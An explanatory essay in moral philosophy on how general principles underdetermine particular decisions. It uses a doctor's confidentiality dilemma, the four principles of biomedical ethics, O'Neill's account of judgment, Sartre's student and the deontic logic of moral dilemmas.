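# From moral principles to decisions: underdetermination and the debate over deduction, intuition and practical wisdom

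## Principles, cases and practical deliberation

Moral principles such as "keep your promises", "tell the truth" and "do not hurt anyone" are general statements about how people should act, but a person deciding what to do must choose a particular act in a particular situation. How to get from principles to decisions is an old question in moral philosophy and a practical one in medicine, law and other professions with written codes of ethics. Davis (2012), in *Applying Principles to Cases and the Problem of Judgment*, observes that two difficulties recur. It may be unclear whether a principle applies to the case, or two principles may both seem to apply and point to different acts.

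### Deliberating about what to do

Practical deliberation is reasoning that ends in a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) treats moral reasoning as one kind of practical deliberation, in which a person thinks about what they morally ought to do and, if the reasoning succeeds, forms an intention to act. The entry borrows an example from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student asked him in occupied Paris during the Second World War whether to stay with his mother, who would otherwise have been alone, or leave to join the Free French forces in England. The student had already deliberated enough to narrow his predicament to two courses of action, but he still had to choose between them, and Sartre doubted that reasoning could settle the choice.

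Many moral decisions need no deliberation. A driver who sees a child run into the road should brake. Deliberation is appropriate when there is time to think and the answer is not obvious.

Asking what makes acts right is different from deliberating about what to do. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, the British philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) asked whether right acts share some general character that makes them right. An answer would be a theoretical claim about all right acts, and reaching it would not require anyone to act. Someone who deliberates takes certain moral beliefs as given and tries to work out what to do based on them. Success in one inquiry does not guarantee success in the other. A philosopher with a complete theory of right action may still not know whether to lend her brother money again, and a good nurse may know what to do for a patient without having any theory.

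### Norms and duties

A norm is any general standard for what people should do or not do. Principles and rules are both norms, but principles are broader. "Keep your promises" is a principle, since it covers lunch dates, loans and wedding vows, while "Return library books by the date on the slip" is a rule. In *Principles and Other Emerging Paradigms in Bioethics*, the philosopher Tom Beauchamp, a central figure in modern medical ethics, describes principles as relatively general norms and rules as more specific and narrower in scope. He rightly avoids a sharp distinction, because whether a norm seems to be a principle or a rule depends on what it is compared with. "Keep confidences" looks like a rule beside "respect people's choices about their own lives" but like a principle beside "do not leave test results on an answering machine".

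A norm can be general and still allow exceptions. "One should normally help those in dire need" refers to no particular person and covers countless situations, but the word "normally" allows for cases in which one need not help.

A pro tanto duty always counts in favour of an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. (Ross called it a "prima facie duty", which can mislead because it suggests a duty that exists only at first sight.) An all-things-considered duty is what a person ought to do given every relevant consideration. Suppose a woman has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday, but that morning her father falls and needs a lift to hospital. Her all-things-considered duty is to drive her father. Her promise remains a reason to help her friend even after she decides to take him, which is why she owes the friend a phone call and perhaps help on another Saturday.

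Pro tanto duties are more binding than rules of thumb. Beauchamp describes the obligations of medical ethics as firm, meaning that a person may set one aside only when it conflicts with another obligation that it does not override. The woman would not have been justified in skipping the move because she felt like staying in bed.

### Standards and guides

The principles that explain why acts are right may differ from those that help people decide what to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls the first "standards" and the second "guides", and illustrates the difference with the stock market. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success in trading consists in, but it is nearly useless to someone choosing shares, who would do better with "have a diversified portfolio".

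Moral theories differ over whether one principle can serve as both a standard of right action and a guide to making decisions. Utilitarians hold that an act is right if it brings about the most happiness or well-being overall. Most of them agree with John Stuart Mill that individuals should seldom try to calculate this when making decisions, and should rely instead on familiar rules such as "do not lie". For these utilitarians, the principle of utility is the standard and the rules are guides. Some even accept that, by this standard, it might be best for people to stop believing in the principle. Immanuel Kant, by contrast, appears to have wanted a single principle for both purposes. In one version, his categorical imperative requires people to act only on maxims (roughly, the intentions behind their acts) that they could will as universal laws. Kant offered this both as the deepest explanation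 of why acts are wrong and as a test that people could apply before acting.

The distinction affects which complaints against a principle are fair. A principle that gives a person no help in deciding has failed as a guide, but it may still be a good standard, just as "buy low and sell high" is true however little it helps. A principle can also be useful in deliberation even when applying it takes judgment and sensitivity, and the dispute over how people apply principles to cases is largely about what that judgment consists of.

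### The doctor's case

A doctor's patient, an adult of sound mind, has a serious infectious disease. His partner does not know about the disease and runs a substantial risk of catching it. The doctor has explained the danger and asked the patient to tell his partner, but the patient refuses. Local law permits the doctor to warn the partner but does not require it. The doctor has a duty to keep the patient's confidence and a duty to prevent harm to the partner.

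Both duties are serious. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, bases confidentiality on trust. Its *Confidentiality* guidance on serious communicable diseases warns that patients may avoid seeking help, or may under-report their symptoms, if they expect a doctor to pass on what they disclose. A breach could therefore harm many people other than this patient, including the partners of future patients who stay away. But if nobody mentions the danger, a particular person cannot take precautions and may become gravely ill.

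The doctor has at least five options:

1. Stay silent, and go on treating the patient.
2. Try again to persuade him to tell his partner.
3. Set a deadline, and tell him that the partner will get a warning if he has not spoken by then.
4. Warn the partner through a health agency, whose staff make the contact.
5. Warn the partner directly.

All of these have close parallels in medical practice or teaching. In *An HIV Diagnosis, Option Assessment*, Schwab (2005) discusses a fictional patient, Mr. Jonsen, who may be putting others at risk. Schwab prefers that the doctor keep Mr. Jonsen talking, partly because this gives him time to take in the diagnosis and gives the doctor time to persuade him. Schwab advises against only making a note in the chart, because that violated both the American Medical Association's code at the time and a state reporting law. In a worked case in the British medical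 magazine Pulse, Dr Peters has a patient, Maria, who is reluctant to tell her partner that she has HIV but agrees to come back the next day. He sets himself something like a deadline, resolving to tell the partner himself if she doesn't return or if he can't persuade her.

Health agencies have a gentler form of the deadline. In what the CDC, the US public health agency, calls "contract referral", a patient agrees to notify a particular partner within a set time. This requires the patient's agreement, which the doctor in the present case does not have. The CDC's *Partner Services* page also describes health department staff who coach patients on what to say or join them in telling the partner.

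The GMC permits a direct warning if the partner is at risk of an infection likely to cause serious harm and the patient has not told the partner and cannot be persuaded to. The doctor should tell the patient beforehand if practicable and safe, and should keep the patient's identity from the partner if practicable. The AMA's *Routine Universal Screening for HIV* (2022) is broadly similar. Physicians should try to persuade the patient to stop endangering others and should follow state and local rules on reporting. If those rules permit, physicians may notify the endangered person without revealing the source. But leaving out the name will often do little to protect the patient's identity, because a person who has had only one partner for years will know who it was.

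The operative word in both documents is "may". The GMC lists factors that a doctor must consider before disclosing information in the public interest without consent, but it does not assign them weights. They include the likely effect on the patient's health and future treatment, the effect on public trust in doctors, the harm to others if the doctor does not disclose the information, the patient's own views, and whether a less intrusive step would be enough.

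Small changes in the facts would make this a different problem. *HIV disclosure*, from the British medical defence organisation MDDUS, describes the case of Mr K, who refuses to tell his wife that he has HIV. By the time his doctors ask for advice, treatment has made the virus undetectable in his blood and the couple are using barrier protection. The risk to his wife is now much lower, so the duty to prevent harm gives the doctors far less reason to break his confidence than it would if the risk were substantial.

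Timing also matters. The doctor can try persuasion on Monday and set a deadline on Thursday, but cannot take back a warning once the partner has heard it. Waiting is risky too, because the partner may catch the disease while the doctor is still trying to persuade the patient.

### The four principles of biomedical ethics

The best-known list of principles for cases like this one comes from Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* first appeared in 1979 and reached its eighth edition in 2019. The principles are respect for autonomy (respect the decisions of people capable of making their own), non-maleficence (avoid causing harm), beneficence (provide benefits, and balance them against risks and costs) and justice (distribute benefits, risks and costs fairly). Shea, a critic of the approach, considers it probably the most popular in the field in *Forty Years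 of the Four Principles* (2020).

The doctor's two duties do not correspond one-to-one with two of the four principles. In its summary of the principles, *Empirical investigation of the ethical reasoning of physicians and molecular biologists* places preventing harm under beneficence and only inflicting it under non-maleficence. Because the threat to the partner comes from the disease rather than from anything the doctor has done, the case for a warning rests mainly on beneficence. Childress and Beauchamp (2021), in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics*, defend confidentiality partly by appeal to autonomy and privacy and partly by its good consequences, since diagnosis and treatment depend on trust. Beneficence therefore gives reasons both for warning the partner and for keeping the patient's confidence. Justice is less relevant here, although one might ask whether it is fair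 for the partner to bear the risk of the patient's silence.

Beauchamp and Childress do not rank their four principles. Beauchamp rejects both absolute rules and any fixed order of priority, and he does not consider it a flaw that principles leave room for judgment. Following the philosopher Henry Richardson, he expects people to make their norms more precise as new cases arise. The rival lists Shea mentions range from one principle, as in utilitarianism, to ten.

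The history of the list also shows how people can share guides without sharing a standard. In the 1970s Beauchamp and Childress taught an intensive course together at Georgetown University's Kennedy Institute of Ethics. The course presented them as adversaries, according to Bioethics Today's *In Memoriam A Tribute to Tom L. Beauchamp*. Beauchamp was the rule utilitarian, who justifies moral rules by the good that comes of people following them. Childress was the rule deontologist, who holds that the authority of moral rules does not rest on results alone. They found that their theories still overlapped on several principles, and they wrote the book together.

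### Deduction, intuition and practical wisdom

Three classic accounts describe how someone who accepts such principles arrives at a decision.

In deduction, or subsumption, a person places the case under a norm and infers the verdict from the norm and the facts. Beauchamp gives the inference this form in *The Nature of Applied Ethics*: every act of a certain description is obligatory, this act fits the description, so this act is obligatory. The doctor might start from the norm that doctors must warn anyone whom a patient puts in serious danger, observe that the patient puts the partner in serious danger, and conclude that a warning is obligatory.

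According to the intuition-based account, which owes much to Ross, a person considers the facts and judges what is right in that particular situation, without inferring the judgment from a norm. The doctor considers the danger to the partner and the patient's trust together, and comes to see one of the five options as the right one.

Practical wisdom, which Aristotle called *phronesis*, is a trained ability to see what matters in a situation and deliberate well about it, and it is tied to good character. A doctor who has it might notice that the patient is more frightened than stubborn and begin the next conversation by asking what he thinks will happen when his partner finds out.

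## What it means for principles to underdetermine a decision

Principles underdetermine a decision when someone who accepts them and knows the relevant facts still cannot tell from them which act to choose. This can happen either because the principles permit several of the available acts or because every available act violates at least one principle.

### A model with sets

Let A be the set of acts available to a person who accepts the principles P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ. Given the facts, each principle Pᵢ permits some of the acts in A and rules out the others. Write Sᵢ for the set of acts that Pᵢ permits. The acts that satisfy every principle make up the intersection:

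S = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

If S contains exactly one act, the principles settle the choice. If S contains several acts, the principles leave latitude, and the person can do any of them without violating a principle. If S is empty, the principles conflict, and whatever the person does will violate at least one of them.

Applying the model to the doctor's case requires wording the two duties precisely enough to tell which options they permit. Suppose the duty of confidence forbids the doctor to disclose the diagnosis without the patient's consent, or to threaten to disclose it. Suppose also that the duty to prevent harm requires the doctor to choose an option that results in the partner learning of the danger soon. Whether an option meets that requirement depends on whether the patient will give in to further persuasion.

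| Option | Keeps the confidence | Protects the partner if persuasion will fail | Protects the partner if persuasion will succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stay silent | Yes | No | No |
| 2. Try again to persuade him | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Set a deadline | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Warn through a health agency | No | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Warn the partner directly | No | Yes | Yes |

If persuasion will fail, the duty of confidence permits options 1 and 2, the duty to prevent harm permits options 3, 4 and 5, and no option satisfies both. If instead another conversation will persuade the patient to tell his partner, trying again is the only option that satisfies both duties, so the same two principles determine the choice.

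The wording of a principle can matter as much as the facts. Suppose the duty of confidence forbids disclosure but not the threat of it. If the patient is going to give in, he will speak before the deadline, and the doctor will never have to carry out the threat. Setting a deadline then also satisfies both duties, so the doctor may persuade the patient with or without one.

The model records only whether an act satisfies a duty, not how much the duty weighs. In the model, the woman who had to choose between her friend's move and her father's trip to hospital faces a conflict, yet she decided easily because one duty was obviously weightier. An empty intersection means that the person needs something beyond the two duties to decide, such as a ranking or a judgment about their weight. It does not mean that every option is wrong, or even that the decision is hard.

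Ranking the principles may not be enough either. Suppose the doctor also believes that preventing grave harm comes before keeping a confidence. If persuasion will fail, this rules out options 1 and 2 but leaves three ways to warn the partner. The doctor could then add the GMC's concern for less intrusive steps. A deadline gives the patient a last chance to tell the partner himself, while an agency might do more to keep his name private. It is not obvious which of these is less intrusive.

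### The argument from generality

The doctor's case is only one example. A more ambitious argument aims to show that principles can never do the whole work of choosing an act:

1. Principles are general.
2. A general description fits many different acts.
3. A decision selects one act.
4. Whatever selects that act is either a further principle or something other than a principle.
5. A further principle is also general, so it too fits many acts.

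It follows that, sooner or later, something other than a principle has to select the act.

Onora O'Neill (2007), in *Normativity and Practical Judgement*, states that norms cannot fully specify which act to do, because norms are indeterminate and acts are determinate. Dunn (2026), in *On Act-Types and Act-Tokens*, explains this contrast by distinguishing act-types from act-tokens. "Flying to Paris" is an act-type, which many people can perform on many occasions. Taking the 7:05 p.m. Air France flight from New York last Tuesday is an act-token, a single event. Principles concern types, but each actual act is a token. "Try again to persuade him" is also a type. The doctor could do it by phone tonight or in the surgery on Thursday, and could begin with the partner's health or the patient's own fears.

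Dunn traces the idea to Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals*, where Kant held that the moral law can prescribe only the maxims of actions, not the actions themselves, which leaves a "playroom" for free choice about how to act and how much to do. Scholars disagree about the size of this playroom. A duty to help others clearly lets people choose whom to help and how, but it is less clear that they may decline to help on some occasion because they would rather do something else. *Kant on Imperfect Duties* defends a generous reading, based partly on a footnote in which Kant defines a perfect duty as one that allows no exception in the interest of inclination. This suggests that imperfect duties, such as the duty to help, do allow such exceptions.

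A description can fit many different acts, and the same act can be described in many ways. In *Modern moral philosophy and the problem of relevant descriptions*, O'Neill (2004) discusses a well-known example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man moves his arm up and down, and by doing so he pumps water into a cistern, poisons a water supply, poisons the people in a villa and kills a group of war criminals. All of these descriptions are true, but they differ greatly in moral significance. Similarly, a doctor who phones the partner breaks a confidence, protects someone from infection and perhaps gives other patients a reason to stay away. Which principles seem relevant depends on which description the doctor has in mind. Anscombe thought this problem was fatal to Kant's ethics and to Mill's. O'Neill replies, reasonably, that it would affect almost anyone who judges acts under descriptions,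 including the followers of Aristotle whom Anscombe inspired.

### Rules for applying rules

The last step of the argument, that a further principle only raises the same problem again, goes back to Kant. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (A133/B172), he describes judgment as the ability to tell whether something falls under a rule. Adding rules for how to apply the original ones cannot replace this ability, because a person would need judgment to apply those rules too. If every application of a rule required another rule, nobody could ever apply any.

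Suppose the doctor accepts the rule "warn anyone whom a patient puts in serious danger" and wonders whether this danger is serious. A colleague offers a second rule, that a danger is serious if the disease is grave and the chance of catching it is substantial. The doctor now has to judge whether the chance is substantial. A numerical threshold would help, but the doctor would still have to decide which estimate of the risk to compare with it and what period that estimate should cover.

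Kant concluded that judgment is "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". He had in mind doctors and lawyers who know the theory of their subject but go wrong over actual cases. In Dunn's version, a doctor has the concept of typhoid but cannot recognise a patient who has it. Kant was ruling out a complete set of instructions for judging, but he thought people could improve. O'Neill (1986) points out in *The Power of Example* that he thought examples sharpen judgment, and that he compared them to the walking frame in which a small child learns to walk.

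Ludwig Wittgenstein raised a related difficulty in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A pupil who has learned to write out series of numbers by following orders such as "add 2" does well up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When his teacher objects, he replies that he is going on in the same way. The teacher can point to the earlier numbers or explain the order again, but the pupil can interpret both to fit what he wrote. If following a rule always required interpreting it, the interpretation would need interpreting too. Wittgenstein answered that there is a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation. People show this grasp in what they do, against a background of training and shared practice.

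Lewis Carroll had already described a regress of this kind in logic in his dialogue "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), which LeBar reconstructs in *Constructivism and particularism*. Achilles accepts a premise P, and also accepts that if P is true then Z is true. He wants to conclude Z, but the Tortoise persuades him that he needs a further premise, that if both of these premises are true then Z is true. Once Achilles adds it, the Tortoise asks for another premise linking all three to Z, and so on. Achilles can keep adding premises forever without reaching the conclusion. On the usual interpretation, which LeBar accepts, his mistake is to treat a rule of inference as one more premise. Inferring is something a person does with premises, and adding more of them doesn't accomplish it. LeBar thinks Kant had found the same problem, since knowing a rule is different from acting on it.

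These regresses show that applying a principle takes judgment that no further rule can supply, but they do not show that the principle leaves the choice open. Achilles has to do something besides accept premises, but there is no doubt about what he should conclude. Likewise, the pupil who reaches 1,000 needs more than another rule, but only 1,002 is correct. Principles leave a choice open only if several acts, or none, satisfy them when someone applies them competently.

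### Objections to the argument

Some rules fix a single result that anyone who can follow instructions will reach. In the Judicial Power Project's *Past, Present and Future*, O'Neill quotes a definition of an algorithm as a finite procedure, in a fixed vocabulary of symbols, that a person can carry out without insight or intelligence. In long division, for example, everyone who correctly divides 986 by 17 gets 58, because mathematicians stipulate which symbols there are and what counts as a correct step. Nobody has done the same for "harm" or "trust", and O'Neill does not expect anyone to find an algorithm for ethics. Institutions sometimes come close in a small area. For example, a rule that a laboratory must report every positive test to the health department within three days leaves its staff very little to decide.

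Maximising principles are a more troublesome counterexample, because they cover every choice a person could face. "Do whatever will produce the most well-being" is as general as a principle can be. But in any one situation it permits only the best act, or the acts that tie for best. If V(a) is the amount of well-being that act a would produce, then

S = {a in A : V(a) ≥ V(b) for every b in A}

and S has just one member unless there is a tie. The example exposes a gap in the argument. A general description fits many acts if one counts acts in every situation that people might be in. It does not follow that it fits more than one of the acts available to this person now.

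According to a reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, O'Neill answers utilitarians that no one can list all their options, foresee most of the consequences, or find a plausible way to compare the utilities of everyone affected. In practice, then, utilitarians find it just as difficult as Kantians to identify the act they should do. This is a good point about the principle of utility as a guide, but it does little to repair the argument. Someone who cannot foresee consequences lacks facts, and underdetermination concerns what remains open when the facts are known. Comparisons between people may be an exception. If there is no fact about how the patient's distress compares with the partner's safety, even someone who knew everything could not work out V.

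Several general principles can together single out one act, even though each permits many. Among the whole numbers from 1 to 9, four are even and four are prime, but only 2 is both. The argument therefore fails for short lists of options like the doctor's, where a third or fourth principle may leave exactly one. It is much stronger when acts are specified in full detail, because no set of moral principles that anyone accepts determines the minute at which the doctor should phone, or every word of the conversation.

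But people may not decide on acts in all their detail. O'Neill argues that a particular act does not exist until someone has performed it, so deliberation can only be about types of act. Dunn rejects this in his earlier article, *Reflections of Reason* (2023). He replies that a person can have a particular act in mind before it exists, and that Kant himself wrote of bringing "an action possible to me" under a practical law. The argument from generality is more secure if Dunn is right, because on O'Neill's view a decision is itself somewhat general. A doctor who decides to phone on Thursday morning has not decided on a tone of voice, and a norm could in theory be as detailed as that decision. The generality of norms alone would then not explain why they leave choices open. One would have to add that "prevent harm" and "keep confidences" are far less detailed than the decisions people have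 to make with them.

Even where the argument succeeds, it shows only that something other than a principle selects the act. That could be trained judgment, habit, a passing preference or a coin toss.

### O'Neill on latitude and judgment

O'Neill agrees that principles never fully determine an act, but she does not regard this as a defect, because principles guide people by constraining what they do. A principle against lying rules out many remarks but leaves many honest ones to choose from, and it would be odd to call that a failure. Beauchamp takes a similar view of medical ethics.

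She also points out that people hardly ever act on one principle at a time. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes her example of a shopper deciding whether to buy margarine. The shopper considers the price and what the family likes to eat, and of course does not steal the margarine or assault the shopkeeper. None of these considerations determines the purchase, but together they leave far fewer options than any one would. In the set model, each additional principle can remove acts from S.

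The task of judgment is then to look for an act that satisfies several norms at once. In O'Neill's example, someone breaking bad news must be honest, must not destroy the other person's confidence, and must not obscure the message with euphemisms. Nobody could deduce the right words from the principle of honesty, so the speaker has to think of something to say, check it against all three requirements, and try again if it fails one. O'Neill contrasts this with the view that people choose among ways of following a norm by blind "picking", without reasons.

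O'Neill distinguishes this kind of judgment from classifying things that already exist. A court deciding whether driving off in someone else's car was theft or borrowing is classifying a past act. A judge passing sentence has no existing act to classify and must shape what happens next. O'Neill calls this "enacting" a principle, as opposed to applying it. The reviewer agrees with much of her account but finds the difference hard to see and doubts that Kant drew it. Still, one can accept her description of the search without settling what to call it.

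The doctor could use the same method to look beyond the five options. For example, the doctor could offer to see the couple together, so that the patient can break the news himself with someone there to answer questions. If the patient agrees, the doctor keeps his confidence and the partner learns of the danger. In the model, the doctor has found a new member of A, and the set S is no longer empty.

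Adding a principle can remove acts from S but never add any, so it can help only when the existing principles permit too many acts, not when they permit none. If the patient will refuse every proposal that ends with his partner finding out, no act satisfies both duties. O'Neill's account is therefore much more convincing about cases where principles leave latitude than about cases where they conflict.

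O'Neill denies that there is any common measure for trading off competing principles, and allows that deliberation must eventually end in "mere picking". LeBar calls this a counsel of despair and argues that O'Neill faces a dilemma. If some ways of resolving a conflict are better than others, then there are standards for good deliberation that are not principles, and O'Neill has not explained them. If no way is better, practical reasoning rests in the end on something that is not rational.

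The objection has little force where only latitude is at stake. It is fine to simply pick between a phone call at nine and one at ten, but it would be much more disturbing if the doctor had to choose between the partner's health and the patient's trust in the same way. O'Neill does not seem to think that all such choices are arbitrary. Writing about courts, she says that balancing facts is unavoidable and sometimes very difficult, and she says much the same about weighing laws against each other. But she does not explain what makes one balance better than another. LeBar hopes to find the answer in Aristotle's account of practical wisdom, but admits that this account describes what people do when they judge and is not a theory of how to do it.

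### What the claim does not imply

Uncertainty about what to do often comes from a lack of information. The doctor does not know whether the patient will give in, and so does not know which column of the table applies. We can test whether the principles also underdetermine the choice by supposing that the doctor gets a reliable answer to every factual question. If the patient will give in, the difficulty disappears. If he will not, the doctor knows what each option would lead to but still cannot satisfy both duties.

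Underdetermination does not imply moral scepticism, the view that there are no moral truths or that nobody can know them. Two principles can both be true and leave a choice open, and there may be a right act that the principles alone do not identify. Conversely, Davis observes in *Applying Principles to Cases and the Problem of Judgment* that a principle can be inconsistent with morality and still apply to a case in a particular way. For example, a clinic's rule that staff must turn away anyone who cannot pay in advance may be cruel, but the receptionist will know what it requires when a patient arrives without money.

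Particularists hold that moral judgment does not depend on moral principles. Some of them appeal to the gap between principles and cases, but the gap does not prove them right. Principles can help us decide without determining the decision, just as a budget helps a family shop wisely without determining what they eat. O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism in ethics*, observes that hardly anyone believes ethics needs principles and no judgment. The serious disagreement is over whether ethics needs both or judgment is enough. Kant thought it needs both, and insisted that no rules could replace judgment.

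Philosophers of science use the word "underdetermination" for the claim that the same particular observations can fit several rival general theories. In ethics, general principles fail to fix a particular act. Rival theories also contradict one another, so at most one of them is true, whereas two permitted acts may both be acceptable. Scientists can often suspend judgment while they collect more data, but the doctor cannot, because waiting is one of the options.

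### Weak and strong versions

On the weak version of the claim, principles sometimes leave a choice open. On the strong version, they never settle any choice.

The case of the doctor whose patient will not give in is enough to establish the weak version, which needs only one good example. The claim concerns the principles that a person accepts, and the doctor has to decide with those, so the example holds even if a better set of principles would have settled the case.

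People who seem to hold the strong version do not all mean the same thing. O'Neill writes that rules, laws and principles "always underdetermine judgement". This is true if a principle must fix every detail of an act to settle a choice, but it would be false as a claim about the choices people usually care about. Suppose a neighbour asks the doctor, out of curiosity, what is wrong with the patient. The duty of confidence forbids answering, and no other duty gives the doctor a reason to answer. The principles settle whether to tell the neighbour, though they leave open how the doctor changes the subject.

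Hardman and Hutchinson (2023), in *Rules, practices and principles*, come closer to the strong version. They argue that the general principles of bioethics are "impotent" as guides to action when people formulate them apart from any particular practice. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they argue that words get their sense from the situations in which people use them. A coach who tells a runner "I promise you'll win tomorrow" is expressing confidence, and has not broken a promise if the runner loses. So hearing someone say "I promise" is not enough to tell whether "keep your promises" applies. Hardman and Hutchinson think the problem is worse for "autonomy" and "justice", because philosophers define these words by reflecting on them in the abstract.

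Hardman and Hutchinson are right that a bare list of abstract nouns would be little help to the doctor. But they also accept that principles can guide people within a practice, and medicine is a practice. Medical training, professional guidance and long experience have given "keep the patient's confidence" a fairly definite meaning in a clinic. Words that depend on context can still be useful. In their own opening example, someone asks a colleague to pass a syringe, and the colleague understands at once.

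When principles leave several acts open, the importance of the choice depends on how those acts differ. It makes almost no difference which of two polite ways the doctor uses to put off the neighbour. But if the doctor has decided to set the patient a deadline, choosing two months rather than two days could determine whether the partner catches the disease.

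## Conflicts between norms and what would resolve them

When two norms conflict, no available act satisfies both. Some situations only look like this, and many real conflicts are easy to resolve.

### Apparent conflicts, overriding duties and dilemmas

A conflict is only apparent if one of the norms does not apply, or if an act the person has overlooked satisfies both. Suppose the doctor learns that the patient's partner already knows about the disease and takes precautions. The doctor can then keep the confidence without failing the partner.

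In other conflicts both norms apply, but one overrides the other. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus defines justice as telling the truth and paying one's debts. Socrates objects that it would be wrong to return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has gone out of his mind. The debt still matters, but protecting people from harm matters more, and the borrower can return the weapon when the friend recovers.

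Terrance McConnell's *Moral Dilemmas*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a dilemma as a conflict between two duties in which neither overrides the other and the person can do either act but not both. Sayre-McCord's *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which whatever the person does is morally wrong and gives grounds for blame or guilt.

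A much-discussed example comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi concentration camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will die, and that both will die if she refuses. Ranking norms by importance cannot help her, because her duty to save each child comes from the same norm.

People can easily mistake ignorance for a dilemma when one duty overrides the other but they cannot tell which. Everyone agrees that this happens, but philosophers disagree over whether there are any real dilemmas. *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (McConnell, 1978) compares moral conflicts with open questions in history and physics. Some evidence may support one hypothesis and some a rival, but we shouldn't conclude that neither is correct just because we don't know which one is.

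### Sartre's student

Sartre described his student's predicament in a lecture, published in English as *Existentialism Is a Humanism* (1946). The student's elder brother had died in the German offensive of 1940, and the student wanted to avenge him. His parents were quarrelling, his father leaned towards collaborating with the Germans, and he was his mother's one consolation. He was sure to help her by staying, but if he left to join the Free French, he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp, or reach England and spend the war filling in forms.

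Sartre considered several sources of guidance and rejected them all. Christian doctrine required the student to love his neighbour and take the harder road, but it didn't specify which neighbour to put first or which road was harder. Kant's ethics required him to treat people as ends and never merely as means. If he stayed, he would treat his mother as an end but might treat the soldiers who fought on his behalf as means, and if he left, he would risk the reverse.

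The student then considered following his feelings and staying if he loved his mother enough to give up everything else. Sartre replied that the student could show his love was that strong only by staying, so he could not consult the feeling before acting on it. Asking for advice was no better, because someone who consults a priest in the Resistance already knows roughly what the priest will say. Sartre's own advice was "You are free, therefore choose".

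These arguments vary in quality. If the student goes to war, he fails to help his mother, but it is hard to see how he uses her as a means to anything. People can also learn something about their feelings from what they have already done, and the student had presumably been looking after his mother for some time. But Sartre was right that "love your neighbour" does not determine which neighbour to help when two need it.

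The student's difficulty was not only factual. Suppose he knew that he would reach England and save the lives of four soldiers, and that his mother would survive but never recover her spirits. It still isn't obvious what he should do. Some philosophers disagree, and think he was simply uncertain about the consequences. On their view, he should have gone if he was sure to make a difference to the war, and stayed if he was sure to make none.

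That does not rule out that one duty would override the other, and it does not support Sartre's conclusion that no general moral rule can show anyone what to do. "Love your neighbour", for example, would have forbidden the student to denounce his neighbours to the occupiers.

### Why dilemmas seem contradictory

Some philosophers argue that dilemmas are impossible because they lead to a contradiction. Here A stands for the student staying with his mother, and B for his joining the Free French. OA means "the student ought, all things considered, to do A", and ◇A means "the student can do A".

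1. OA
2. OB
3. ¬◇(A ∧ B): he cannot do both.
4. (OA ∧ OB) → O(A ∧ B): if he ought to do each, he ought to do both.
5. O(A ∧ B) → ◇(A ∧ B): if he ought to do both, he can do both.
6. O(A ∧ B), from 1, 2 and 4.
7. ¬O(A ∧ B), from 3 and 5.

Lines 6 and 7 contradict each other, so at least one of the first five lines is false. Lines 1 to 3 describe the dilemma. Line 4 applies the agglomeration principle, and line 5 applies the principle that "ought" implies "can". The argument does not rule out conflicts in which one duty overrides the other, because the overridden duty is only a pro tanto duty, which makes either line 1 or line 2 false.

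Opponents of dilemmas, including McConnell, conclude that lines 1 to 3 can never all be true. Some of them say that when two duties are equally strong, the person's all-things-considered duty is to fulfil one or the other. This is plausible for a rescuer who can save only one of two drowning strangers, since few people would say that she does wrong whichever she saves. It is harder to accept for Sophie, who must choose a child to die.

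E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg accepted that moral dilemmas exist and rejected the principle that "ought" implies "can". Ordinary speech gives them some support, since we might say that a man who has gambled away a loan ought to repay it today even though he can't. But one could reply that he ought to have kept the money and now ought to make amends as best he can.

Bernard Williams, a British philosopher who did much to revive interest in dilemmas, rejected the agglomeration principle. As quoted in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011), he argued that someone aware of being in a conflict thinks he ought to do each of two things without thinking he ought to do both, just as he can do each but not both.

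This is a good description of how the student saw his position, but we need to combine duties in other cases. Beirlaen borrows an example from John Horty. The law says that Smith ought either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. Smith is a pacifist and ought not to fight. It follows that he ought to perform alternative service, but only if we can combine the two duties. Beirlaen proposes that two duties combine only if it is possible to fulfil both, so Smith's duties combine but the student's do not.

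A second argument against dilemmas doesn't rely on either of the disputed principles. It assumes that if a person ought to do something, he also ought to do whatever that necessarily involves. Joining the Free French necessarily involves not staying at home, so if the student ought to join, he ought not to stay. But he also ought to stay, so staying is both obligatory and forbidden. Even most defenders of dilemmas are reluctant to accept that, and McConnell recommends this argument to their opponents as the better of the two.

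Defenders usually reject the assumption that whatever an obligatory act necessarily involves is also obligatory. A well-known difficulty for it is that a passer-by ought to bandage a wounded man, which necessarily involves a man being wounded, yet nobody ought to be wounded. Opponents can answer by limiting the assumption to things that the person does. The limited version excludes the man's wound, which is not something the passer-by does, but still applies to the student, since not staying at home is something the student does.

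Anyone who adopts Beirlaen's rule has another reason to limit the assumption. If the student ought to stay, then he ought to "stay or rob a bank", because staying necessarily involves doing one or the other. He also ought to join the Free French. He could fulfil both duties by robbing a bank on his way to England, so Beirlaen's rule combines them into a duty to do both. Since he cannot stay if he goes, doing both necessarily involves robbing a bank, and it would follow that he ought to rob one. Beirlaen can avoid this absurd result because his version of the assumption covers only what follows by logic, and logic alone does not rule out both staying and going.

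### Marcus on consistency

Ruth Barcan Marcus, an American logician, argued that a moral code can produce dilemmas without being inconsistent. By her definition, which McConnell quotes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a set of rules is consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. In a world where every patient told his partner about an infection, doctors could always keep confidences and prevent this kind of harm. The two duties are therefore consistent, even though the doctor cannot fulfil both in this case. A code that forbade all blood sports but required foxhunting would be inconsistent, because nobody could obey it in any world.

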